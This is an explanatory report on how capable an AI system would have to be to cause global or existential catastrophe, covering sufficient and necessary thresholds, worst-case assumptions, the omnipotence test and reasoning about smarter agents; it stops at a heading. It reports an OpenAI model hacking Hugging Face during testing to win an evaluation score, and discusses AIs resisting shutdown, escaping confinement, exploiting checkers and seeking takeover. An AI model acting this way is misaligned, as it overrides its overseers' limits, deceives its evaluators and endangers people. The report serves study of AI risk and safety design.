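# How Capable an AI Would Have to Be to Threaten the World

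## What the question asks

People have argued since the 1960s over whether machines could endanger humanity as a whole, and much of the disagreement is about how capable such a machine would have to be. Some writers imagine an intellect far beyond any human's. Others think one dangerous skill would be enough, or a very large number of systems with ordinary skills. The answer depends on the harm in question, the system that would cause it, and the defences that system would meet.

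Killing a great many people, overthrowing a government, defeating humanity in a war and killing everyone are different harms, and they may require different abilities. Warnings from the autumn of 2026 covered all four. Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI and was speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. In the same article, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, expects that if AI takes over the work of improving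 AI, the resulting systems could easily overpower human civilisation in a conflict. Most people in their circle think such extremes are more likely a few years off.

### Harm, system and defences

A global catastrophe is serious damage to human well-being worldwide. The term is loose. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) covers anything that could bring death and destruction on a global scale, as wars and plagues have done more than once. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* sets a minimum of ten million deaths.

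In an existential catastrophe, humanity either dies out or permanently loses the power to shape its own future. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, uses the philosopher Toby Ord's wording, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. His argument also shows why loss of control should be considered separately. One premise is that AI systems with faulty objectives will seek power in unintended ways and together cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. The next is that they will permanently disempower more or less everyone. Carlsmith leaves the claim that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe to a further premise, so a reader can accept that humans might lose control and still dispute how bad that would be.

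Two more terms describe how strong an AI's position is. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other assets large enough to allow complete world domination. Sotala adds *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society but not to dominate it. This is a much lower bar, because the AI only has to do enough damage before somebody stops it, rather than beat every opponent. Sotala describes a scenario in which many escaped AIs, none of them enormously capable, strike early because each suspects that a stronger rival exists. People eventually contain them, but only after catastrophic losses. Sotala thinks a disaster of that size could still lead to an existential one if it disrupts institutions so badly that a later AI project gets out of hand and does worse.

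The question also has to specify the system, which may be one AI or a large population of them. The same model can do more or less depending on how much computing power its operator gives it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom the blogger Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times the computing power that outsiders use. Access matters at least as much, because an AI that is given access doesn't need the skills to escape. Sotala points out that an AI's owners might let it go, for example for profit, because they trust it, or because they are desperate, whereas in the classic story it breaks out of confinement and has to gather resources while on the run. It might also stay officially confined while a corporation follows its every recommendation, because the advice has never been wrong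 and nobody wants to risk their job by ignoring it.

How much skill at biological attack would amount to a major risk also depends on how good the world is at biological defence, so the threshold changes as defences change. Sotala calls the question highly contextual for this reason. One can ignore the context only for a superintelligence, and only by assuming that it is close to omnipotent.

### Intelligence, capability and power

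Carlsmith uses *intelligence* to mean a loose cluster of cognitive abilities, such as planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. A student who masters organic chemistry in a month shows intelligence in this sense. *Capability* is what a system can do if it tries. A chemist who knows how to make a certain compound, and has the laboratory for it, has that capability even when she isn't using it. *Power* is control over people, resources and events. Someone with the authority to launch a nuclear arsenal has enormous power and, as Sotala notes, could start a third world war with only human intelligence.

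Intelligence tends to produce capability, and capability tends to produce power, but neither step is automatic. According to a well-known argument, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are cleverer, and should therefore think hard before building something cleverer than themselves. Carlsmith finds this argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human with no education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that culture and inherited technology account for much of what people attribute to intelligence. Humans also control many parts of the process of making AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

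Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt superintelligence development, uses nearly the same wording. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, told CBS News that a massive cluster of AIs, together smarter than all eight billion people, would certainly count. Some critics object that intelligence has many dimensions, so it makes little sense to call one thing "more intelligent" than another. Carlsmith answers that houses also differ along many dimensions, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack. Sotala answers that an AI would only have to excel along the dimensions that matter for doing the harm, which seems to me more useful for the present question.

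### Could it, and would it?

An AI capable of threatening the world might not be inclined to do so, and Carlsmith's argument, which has six premises about the years up to 2070, treats capability and inclination separately. The first premise is largely about capability. It supposes systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, strategy, engineering or persuasion, and that can also make plans and understand what power over humans would gain them. This is much less than superintelligence, since it requires excellence at only some tasks. The next three premises concern whether people would have reasons to build such systems, how much harder it would be to build safe ones, and whether some of those in use would seek power. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and above 10% a year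 later. A reader who is certain that AI will have these capabilities could still reach a low estimate by doubting that it would seek power.

This report is mainly about whether an AI could threaten the world, but whether it would try also matters. Suppose that two AIs could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. Each has a reason to move early, in case the other moves first, so one may make an attempt when its chances are poor. How soon the harm arrives then depends on the AI's goals and rivals as well as its skill. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which is evidence both that it could break into a real company's systems and that it would. Mother Jones treats the attack as a prominent case of a wider tendency among the leading models to put a good evaluation score ahead of what their designers want.

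### Sufficient and necessary thresholds

Suppose now that the harm, the access and the defences are all settled. A *sufficient* threshold is a level of ability such that any AI at or above it could do the harm. A *necessary* threshold is a level such that no AI below it could. The necessary threshold cannot be higher than the sufficient one, and it may be very much lower. For an AI that falls between them the answer depends on its particular mix of skills. ("Level" is itself a simplification, because ability has many dimensions and quite different combinations of skills might be just enough.)

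As Sotala summarises it, Bostrom's argument is that an AI could become superintelligent and that a superintelligence could take over the world. If so, superintelligence is enough for a takeover, but something less might be enough too. Sotala worries that people who think only about the extreme case will overlook a "dumb" AI that has just the abilities a takeover requires.

People often talk past each other because they confuse sufficient thresholds with necessary ones. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told CBS News that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Her remark bears on how soon superintelligence might arrive. Anyone who concludes from it that today's systems could not do worldwide harm has taken a sufficient threshold for a necessary one. The reverse mistake is just as easy to make with the nuclear example. An ordinary human mind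 with launch authority could bring about a world war, so human-level intelligence can be enough when combined with that authority. This does not show what a human-level AI on a rented server could do. A sceptic who argues that superintelligence is decades away and a worried opponent who describes a modest system that designs a virus are not contradicting each other.

The two kinds of threshold also serve different purposes. Showing that humanity will one day have to face the problem requires a sufficient threshold and a reason to expect that AI will reach it. A developer who wants to show, based on ability alone, that a product is safe to release needs a necessary threshold and evidence that the product falls below it. A necessary threshold is much harder to establish, because it means ruling out every route to the harm, including routes nobody has thought of.

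### From Good to Karnofsky

Over sixty years, the argument has moved from capabilities that would be enough to threaten the world towards those an AI would need at a minimum. In the 1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected it to design still better ones, in what he called an intelligence explosion. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, argued in 1993 that humans could no longer foresee events once such minds arrived. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) developed these ideas into a systematic argument about how one AI might gain control of the world. Sotala then asked which particular skills would let an AI do the damage, and called them crucial capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder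 of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued that even AIs about as able as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them.

### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems are now superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics, and they are very good at hacking. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*. METR tracks AI capability more broadly with the *time horizon*. This is the length of task an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,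 found that public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons doubled about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. AI models do less well at work that calls for judgement. They designed evaluations for METR staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and they fell short of humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, AI-designed evaluations have improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

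The trend in these figures is more reliable than the figures themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI, so going from three minutes to thirty is far easier than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Real work is also messier than a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% at monitoring training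 runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data to show that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do, because tasks that a machine can mark are usually tidy. He has a point about the level of ability, but OpenAI's figure still doubled in seven months.

How soon AI reaches a given threshold depends partly on how much it speeds up its own development, and the evidence on that speedup conflicts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly AI that assists researchers rather than working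 alone. Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI, which published richer data, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress on a similar measure.

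## The worst-case AI and the reasons for assuming it

It is hard to show that an AI is too weak to do worldwide harm, because somebody would have to rule out every route to that harm. One response is to assume a worst-case AI, which is as capable and as hostile as it could be. People use this idea in two ways. As a forecast, it is the claim that somebody will build such a system, or one close enough to do the same damage. As a design assumption, it is a rule that engineers build their system as if it might become that powerful, however likely they think that is. Evidence that AI will stay weak therefore counts much less against the design assumption than against the forecast.

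### The forecast

The forecast starts from Bostrom's argument that an AI could become superintelligent and could then take over the world. The argument establishes that this is possible, but not how likely it is or when it might happen. Sotala thinks that is enough to make the argument important, because people have to take such an extreme case into account as long as there is a plausible chance of it.

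The claim that AI could become superintelligent rests partly on hardware speed. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) compare neurons with transistors. Even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, while a transistor can switch on and off billions of times. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, a machine could still think 10,000 times faster than a human. This calculation concerns what physics permits on existing chips and assumes that somebody finds the right computations to run on them.

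Another reason to assume a worst-case AI is that AI may not stay at the human level for long after reaching it. *The Problem* uses the board game Go as evidence. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned without any records of human games, went from no skill at Go to playing far better than any person in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself as many times as needed. Progress has been slower in work that calls for judgement, such as designing evaluations.

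Yudkowsky and Soares point out that groups of humans have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate other groups, as the Spanish conquistadors did. They conclude that an AI might be able to take over with strong superiority on only one or two dimensions. If they are right, a takeover does not require an AI as capable as the worst-case one.

According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, many researchers who worry about AI are much less convinced than MIRI that a single AI will rapidly gain the ability to defeat all of humanity. Even proponents of *AI 2027*, a scenario the reviewer considers relatively extreme, expect several competing AIs that gradually become more capable and more power-seeking. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, complains that people start from formal arguments that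 the worst scenarios would be dire and then talk as if they had shown that such scenarios are likely. Goertzel builds AI and agrees with much of what Bostrom says. He expects machines to surpass people by far more than Einstein surpassed the village idiot, and he expects the step from human-level AI to a transformed world to take well under 16 years. So one can accept nearly all of the forecast about capability and still think disaster is only one possibility among many.

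*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* discusses a different complaint, made by the company Mechanize, that Yudkowsky and Soares present no theory that data could falsify. It is fair to demand that a forecast be falsifiable, but the complaint has little force against a design assumption, which is not a prediction.

### What the extreme case simplifies and hides

Assuming an extremely capable AI makes the argument shorter. Nobody has to guess which plan the AI would follow. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, from a website of essays on AI alignment, explains why. An AI that is at least as good as human civilisation at choosing means to its ends could use any tactic that a human can think of. So if people can describe one plan that would work, the AI has at least that plan and perhaps better ones. (Even such an AI would not be omniscient, since chaos and quantum uncertainty make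 some events unpredictable for any mind, as the discussion at *The Power of Intelligence* brings out.)

In the usual story about the extreme case, a research group builds an AI, which becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over. Critics object that the story has many details, each of which makes the whole less likely, and Sotala (2019) agrees with them in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. If four steps each have an even chance, the probability of the full story is about 6%. But there may be other stories, and if three independent ones each had that probability, the chance of at least one happening would be about 18%. Refuting the usual story therefore removes only part of the risk, and Sotala warns that it may be unwise to focus exclusively on an AI that achieves complete domination.

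The extreme case also draws attention away from the middle of the range. A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* complains that Yudkowsky alternates between the view that people should concentrate on extremely powerful agents and the view that most of the key difficulties arise with AI that is better than humans at some tasks and worse at others. The essay gives the commenter some support. To have a reason to resist being switched off, an AI needs to know that it runs on a computer with an off switch and be able to plan across different subjects. Neither requires superintelligence. Today's models, with their uneven abilities, are clearly in this middle range.

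Anyone who considers only an omnipotent AI also has no reason to ask how quickly human institutions can react, because such an AI would defeat them regardless. But *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI technology advances, and AI systems communicate and make decisions, faster than human institutions can adapt. Developers who are willing to pay for safety may therefore still act too late.

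### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, used the worst-case AI to test designs. Programmers work out what the AI's current code would do if the AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome simply by choosing it. If the code would do something terrible, the design has a bug, and the programmers should fix it even if they are sure that the real AI will never have such power.

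The test removes the AI's limits without changing its goals, so it doesn't assume that the AI is hostile. An AI can pass by staying harmless or by failing safely, for example by pausing to ask its users what they want. Yudkowsky applies the test only to agents that are meant to act in the real world, which excludes a program that only plays chess.

Yudkowsky explains the idea with a rocket. Suppose NASA found that an alignment of four planets would crash the rocket's code and make its engines explode. Even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would still be concerned, because they would conclude that the code handles some general kind of case wrongly and the alignment happened to reveal it. He thinks an AI that would do harm if it were omnipotent has a similar general flaw.

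The test is there because people can't be very confident about how powerful an AI will become, or how fast. If a design is safe only because the AI supposedly can't work out a certain fact or reach a certain option, its safety is no more reliable than the guess that it can't. Yudkowsky says such guesses should not be "load-bearing". For example, programmers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that no gain will come faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would rather have the AI itself detect that it has a new ability, and pause until somebody approves its use. For the same reason, he would give an AI a list of permitted kinds of plan, so that new options stay off limits until the users add them. A list of forbidden plans would miss some of the options when a great many open up.

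Estimates of what the AI can do are still useful for designing a second line of defence. The test follows from Arbital's broader *Non-adversarial principle*, that people should never run a computation that is searching for a way to hurt them, even if they expect it to find nothing. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts down, but the shell doesn't make it acceptable to cause a meltdown deliberately.

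### Can a useful system pass?

An AI that does nothing easily passes this test, but it is hard to design a useful one that does. An AI with unlimited power and the goal of fetching coffee would make sure that nobody switched it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The obvious fix is to make the AI value its off switch, but Arbital describes several ways this could fail. An AI that wants the switch to exist may still want nobody to press it. If it wants people to be able to shut it down whenever they wish, it has a reason to influence their wishes. If it wants to shut down once somebody has pressed the switch, it may first build another agent to finish fetching the coffee. The reasoning behind these failures is so general that it recurs after each fix, and Arbital calls preventing this a major open problem.

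Yudkowsky's answer is an AI that notices when something strange has happened to its abilities and suspends itself. Such a system could do useful work at ordinary levels of ability and stop at higher ones, so in principle it could be useful and still pass the test. But this has much the same problem as the off switch, because the mechanism has to work just when the AI has become far more capable, and the AI must not look for a way round it.

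Modern AI makes the test harder both to apply and to pass. Yudkowsky's wording suits a program that keeps its knowledge, its list of options and its way of ranking them in separate parts, because one can then imagine it with complete knowledge and unlimited options but the same way of ranking them. A neural network isn't neatly divided like this, so it isn't clear which system "the same model, but omniscient" would be. A model's behaviour still provides some evidence. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to get a good evaluation score, seems unlikely to have held back if it had been all-powerful.

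The test can also miss an AI that is dangerous because it is too weak. In *Robustness to scale*, Garrabrant (2018) asks whether a design stays safe, or at least fails gracefully, when its abilities increase or decrease. For increases, he suggests imagining that the AI maximised whatever it optimises for, which is close to Yudkowsky's test. For decreases, he imagines an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. If its predictions were poor, the errors could multiply as the AI stacked one predicted human on another, and it might end up pursuing what amounts to a random goal. This AI might well pass the omnipotence test, which assumes perfect predictions, and still do harm at its real level of ability.

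Garrabrant adds that the parts of a system may grow at different rates. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for faults, a suggester that grows faster may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In the discussion under Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, a commenter called Paul asks whether a system really has to stay safe if one part becomes omniscient and the others don't. He thinks that would be nice to have but ambitious. He doubts that large gaps would develop unnoticed, and he thinks people can state fairly precisely how small the gap needs to be. The reply is that the AI should detect the gap and stop, and that Paul hasn't explained what would make the system safe otherwise. Another reader then points out that Paul had called the scenario unlikely, which is different from calling it safe.

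Failing the test also doesn't show that a weak system is dangerous. Most people would presumably fail it, and they manage to work alongside one another. A bridge that would collapse under a thousand times its rated load isn't defective, because engineers know roughly what will drive over it and add a margin. An AI's power is more like the load on a bridge if somebody can state its maximum, and more like the planets in Yudkowsky's example if nobody can. Tests might establish the maximum well enough for one small model that nobody intends to improve. If a company plans to scale up a design, the margin shrinks. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months continued, a tenfold margin in the length of task that models can complete would last about a year. So failing the test is weak evidence that a particular model is dangerous, but much stronger evidence about a design that its makers will keep scaling.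 Garrabrant accepts that people may have to depend on systems that are not very robust, but asks them to realise when they are doing so and to be careful not to push such systems too far.

### Security mindset

The omnipotence test applies what people in computer security call the security mindset. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* takes its definition from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier. Someone with this mindset thinks about how to make things fail, while a good engineer thinks about how to make them work. Schneier's field has to deal with intelligent attackers who search creatively for any flaw in a defence. A system smarter than its designers may likewise find ways of optimising that they didn't foresee.

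One important difference is that attackers exist whatever the defender does, whereas AI developers would be building their own adversary and can try not to. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* presents the argument that security good enough to stop a superintelligence from getting what it wants is unobtainable, and that people who had it would find it very hard to know that they did. On this view "the winning move is not to play", meaning that people should avoid creating the worst-case AI because they have no realistic prospect of beating it.

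Yudkowsky also distinguishes the security mindset from what he calls ordinary paranoia, which many good programmers have. In his dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one character thinks a project as hard as a secure operating system is doomed unless somebody with the full mindset leads it from the start. Another worry in the dialogue is that an ordinary paranoid would struggle to tell who has the mindset, which would make it hard to hire the right adviser.

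### When to expect the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that people in his field conflate several different reasons for assuming the worst. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (Shlegeris, 2021) separates six of them and, for all but one, considers how someone who relies on that reason can respond when told that a scenario is far-fetched. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed sorting such reasons by whether they address when people should believe that things will go badly or when people should concentrate their efforts on the cases in which things do. A person can prepare for the worst without expecting it, so an argument for one may not support the other.

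The clearest reason to expect the worst is an opponent who is looking for your mistakes. If a misaligned AI proposes some actions and ten clever people check them for hidden traps, the AI will probably come up with a trap that they miss. The AI is searching for the tiny fraction of possible actions that would be devastating, so an action can be a threat even if it seems far-fetched and would rarely be picked at random. A sceptic has to show that there is no opponent, that no harmful action exists, or that the harmful actions are too hard for this opponent to find. The last of these depends on the AI's capability, so even this reason doesn't always justify assuming omnipotence. Shlegeris gives less weight than Yudkowsky does to an AI that discovers new physics during training and uses it to break out. He thinks such an AI would probably just wait for its developers to connect it to the internet.

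A different reason to assume the worst case is that most of the possibilities are bad. A ball drawn at random from an urn of nearly all black balls will probably be black, even if nobody is trying to bring that about. Shlegeris's example is an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training can lead to a deceptive AI in more ways than it can lead to a robustly aligned one. If someone objects that the bad outcome is far-fetched, the right answer is that it is the outcome to expect. The argument should then turn to how the possible outcomes are distributed, since humanity would have an even chance if half of them were fine.

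Shlegeris thinks that researchers often confuse these two reasons, and he noticed shortly before writing that he had been doing it himself. Suppose that a misaligned AI could get through its developers' checks in ten ways and they block nine. An AI that is looking for a way through will use the tenth, so the developers have gained almost nothing. The training process that produced the AI is different because it isn't searching for a way past the checks. It is usually some form of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numerical settings in small steps to improve its scores. Suppose that training is equally likely to produce any of a hundred models, and that ten of these are misaligned and able to pass the checks. A change that removes nine of the ten cuts the risk from 10% to 1%. An opponent choosing the model could still pick the remaining dangerous one, but that model can't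 hurt anyone unless training produces it. The risk therefore depends on how common such models are and how often people train. If each run has a 1% risk, the chance of getting at least one dangerous model in a hundred independent runs is about 63%.

*Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* questions whether safety has to hold against an imagined adversary. One reply is that the adversarial pressure comes from the system itself or, in some cases, from the training procedure. This is partly right because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure standing in for what people want may seem fine at first and then break down when something optimises hard for it. If the score rewards answers that merely look right, training will favour models that give them, much as an opponent would. But it will not favour models that would kill people unless those models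 also score better. Worst-case thinking about training is therefore reasonable for any fault that raises the score, but for other faults it is better to ask how common they are.

Sometimes a good outcome requires many things to go right. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and poisons the data. He doesn't find this very likely, but he thinks there are probably a hundred other scenarios about as plausible. If each independently had a one in a thousand chance of happening, there would be about a 10% chance of at least one happening. So a sceptic can be right that a particular scenario probably won't happen, and it can still be worth somebody's time to prevent it. Shlegeris calls this way of thinking "Murphyjitsu". It falls somewhere between Phuong's two questions, because one may well expect some failure without expecting any particular one.

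Ryan Greenblatt suggested a further reason for assuming the worst case, the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans. Shlegeris mentions it in a sentence but doesn't say how it answers a sceptic who finds the worst case far-fetched. The natural answer is that people who tend to underestimate trouble are the ones judging what is far-fetched. That would justify somewhat more pessimism in general, but it can't show that any particular scenario is likely, let alone justify assuming an omnipotent AI.

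### When to prepare for it anyway

Cryptographers designing ways to communicate privately assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they knew that usually nobody is listening. The assumption was simple, and a method that works against a constant eavesdropper also works against an occasional one. Shlegeris finds the same reasoning in AI safety. Researchers sometimes work as if they had no tools for interpreting a model's internals, because they want a method that doesn't depend on such tools. Researchers who reason this way can agree that the situation they assume is surprisingly bad, but argue that a solution to it would probably work however things turn out.

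A little mathematics shows what this reason supports. Let *f*(*d*, *x*) be how well a design *d* does in a situation *x*. For any design, the lowest value of *f* can't be higher than its average value. A design that is good enough in the worst situation is therefore good enough on average too. But there may be no design that is good enough in the worst situation, and the one that comes closest may do poorly in all the others. Shlegeris's answer to the sceptic allows for this, because it applies only as long as nobody has convinced him that his assumptions make the problem impossible. The omnipotence test is open to the same objection, given how little anyone knows about building a useful system that passes. (Whether to choose between policies by their worst outcomes alone, as the maximin rule requires, is a separate matter.)

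The remaining reason is about where effort does the most good. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of avoiding catastrophe, *p*, is a logistic function of how far progress on alignment exceeds the problem's difficulty. This S-shaped curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, and with suitable units its slope is *p*(1 − *p*). The slope is 0.25 at *p* = 50% and about 0.01 at 1% or 99%, so the same small amount of work does roughly 25 times as much good when the odds are even. People who think catastrophe unlikely should therefore aim their work at situations worse than they expect, and people who think it nearly certain should aim at better ones. The security-minded character in Yudkowsky's dialogue reasons this way when she declines to help a careless project because she thinks it has almost no chance of building a secure system.

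Someone who relies on this reason can concede that the situation is far-fetched and still say that their work makes the biggest difference there. But they can't use it to defend work on the very worst case. If the AI is so powerful that nothing anyone does will help, *p* is close to zero, the curve is flat and the effort does almost no good. The calculation also leaves out how likely each situation is and how many people are already working on it, either of which could matter more than the slope.

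Two later reviews of Shlegeris's list disagree about its value. One reviewer calls it "relatively banal meta-commentary" that "under-delivered on an important topic". This reviewer finds no clear thread in the list and thinks that Shlegeris mentions the logistic curve without explaining it. They also say that the post trails off towards the end, where the planning fallacy seems tacked on, and that it offers things to say to a sceptic when it should explain how the arguments differ. The other reviewer hadn't realised they were confused about worst-case thinking until they read the post, and found its framework good.

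The critic is right about the planning fallacy. The complaint about the answers seems too harsh, because different evidence would defeat each of them. An argument that relies on an opponent is undermined by showing that there is no opponent or that it isn't capable enough. An argument that most possibilities are bad fails if most of them are fine, and a cryptographer's assumption stops being useful once somebody proves that no solution can satisfy it.

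## Reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself

Someone who assumes a worst-case AI doesn't have to guess what it would do. Judging whether a less extreme AI could do worldwide harm means thinking about its plans, and people can't expect to work out all the plans of something smarter than they are. Vernor Vinge ran into this difficulty writing fiction. He had published "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially boosted intelligence, and he thought the important story would be a sequel about the first boosted human. He never wrote that sequel, but he tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with a letter that began "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can say that a character is a genius, but has to think of the character's ideas in order to describe them.

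### Forecasting the result without the moves

Vinge's principle is that anyone who could predict every move of a better player could play just as well by making the predicted moves. The usual example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers were far weaker players than Kasparov, so they can't have predicted all its moves. But they knew that it searched for moves that led towards a win, so they could predict the outcome of a game better than the next move. *Vingean uncertainty* means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but fairly sure that it will reach its goal.

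Suppose a spectator has to forecast the next move of Deep Blue, a chess computer, when it has 20 legal moves. She has no idea which is best, so she gives each a probability of 5%. Over many such turns her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because Deep Blue plays one move each turn and so exactly one in 20 of them comes true. Now suppose a second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using her probabilities. She gives each of its moves 5% too, yet she expects Deep Blue to win its game and RandomBlue to lose badly.

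The spectator can forecast the same probabilities for every move by Deep Blue and RandomBlue and still forecast opposite results, because she knows that Deep Blue's choices are connected with what works. A list of probabilities for single moves leaves that connection out. Suppose that in each position only two of the 20 moves avoid disaster, and that she can't tell which two. Deep Blue works out which they are and plays one of them. She still gives each move a 5% chance of being played, because any move might be one of the good ones. RandomBlue picks a good move 10% of the time, so the chance that it does so five turns in a row is one in 100,000. If she could calculate without limit, she would know the good moves and Deep Blue's choice, and the difference between the two kinds of forecast would disappear.

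The same connection affects how she should react to a surprising move. If Deep Blue makes a move that looks terrible, she should suspect that it is better than it looks, but if RandomBlue makes the same move, she should conclude that it is a blunder.

Her confidence in Deep Blue depends on knowing what it is trying to do and having some evidence that it plays well. It also depends on the position, since even a much stronger player can lose after giving up enough pieces at the start. There is no record of past games between AI and humanity, and nobody knows whether an AI would be in a winning position. So Vingean uncertainty supports only the conditional claim that if a much smarter AI wants something, and some way of getting it is within reach, the AI will probably find one. Most of the disagreement about how capable an AI would have to be is about whether such a way exists.

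People can sometimes learn about a smarter agent without knowing its goal. If explorers found an alien machine with hard metal pipes and superconducting cables, they could tell that it moved energy efficiently, even if they didn't know what the energy was for. Energy is useful for almost any purpose. The idea that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means is called instrumental convergence, and it lets people predict, in broad terms, some of what an AI would do.

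### Simple and rich domains

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* discusses agents that have more possible strategies in some domain than people can hold in mind. A domain is an area of activity, and it is rich if it offers far more strategies than anyone can search through. Noughts and crosses is not rich, because two players can fill the nine squares in at most 362,880 orders. A child can learn never to lose, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against that child.

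Chess is much richer: with about 20 legal moves a turn, a game of 40 moves on each side could go in roughly 10<sup>104</sup> ways. Still, the rules fit on a page, so a beginner can list every move that Deep Blue might make next, even without knowing which it will choose. Nobody can make such a list in geopolitics. Governments can invent weapons, break treaties, bribe officials or do something with no precedent, and an outsider with enough money or influence can join the contest.

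A domain can also be richer than it looks. Arbital describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses program that learns to use its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent. Knowing the perfect strategy for the game would not protect the opponent. Something a little like this happened in July 2026, when the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face went outside the test its developers had set. Judging whether an AI's domain is simple requires knowing what the AI can affect as well as the rules of its task.

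Arbital calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can win by means that people wouldn't recognise as a solution even if they saw the plan in advance. For example, someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to run river water over a nearby surface, but they wouldn't have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they didn't know the facts that explain why it works.

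How well we can predict the limits of a smarter agent seems to vary by domain. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) collects arguments on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and the known tricks for exploiting it were often surprising, so more surprises probably remain. People in the tenth century also couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although both groups were human. On the other side, chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough that even an arbitrarily clever agent shouldn't be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. The absence of visible aliens is weak evidence that no civilisation, however advanced, can travel faster than light. A threat that works through persuasion is therefore harder to rule out than one that needs new chemistry.

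An agent can be unpredictable without being smarter than the observer. An AI that is less competent than a human overall may still find a strategy nobody expected by searching among strategies that humans handle badly. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things are of this kind. Yampolskiy proposes, as a rule of thumb, that an observer's surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent, but RandomBlue, which picks its chess moves at random, is a counterexample. A spectator who gives 20 moves equal odds gains about 4.3 bits of information (log<sub>2</sub> 20) on seeing the move, whether RandomBlue or a strong player made it. To tell whether an agent is clever, she has to see whether its surprising moves work.

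### Yampolskiy's proof

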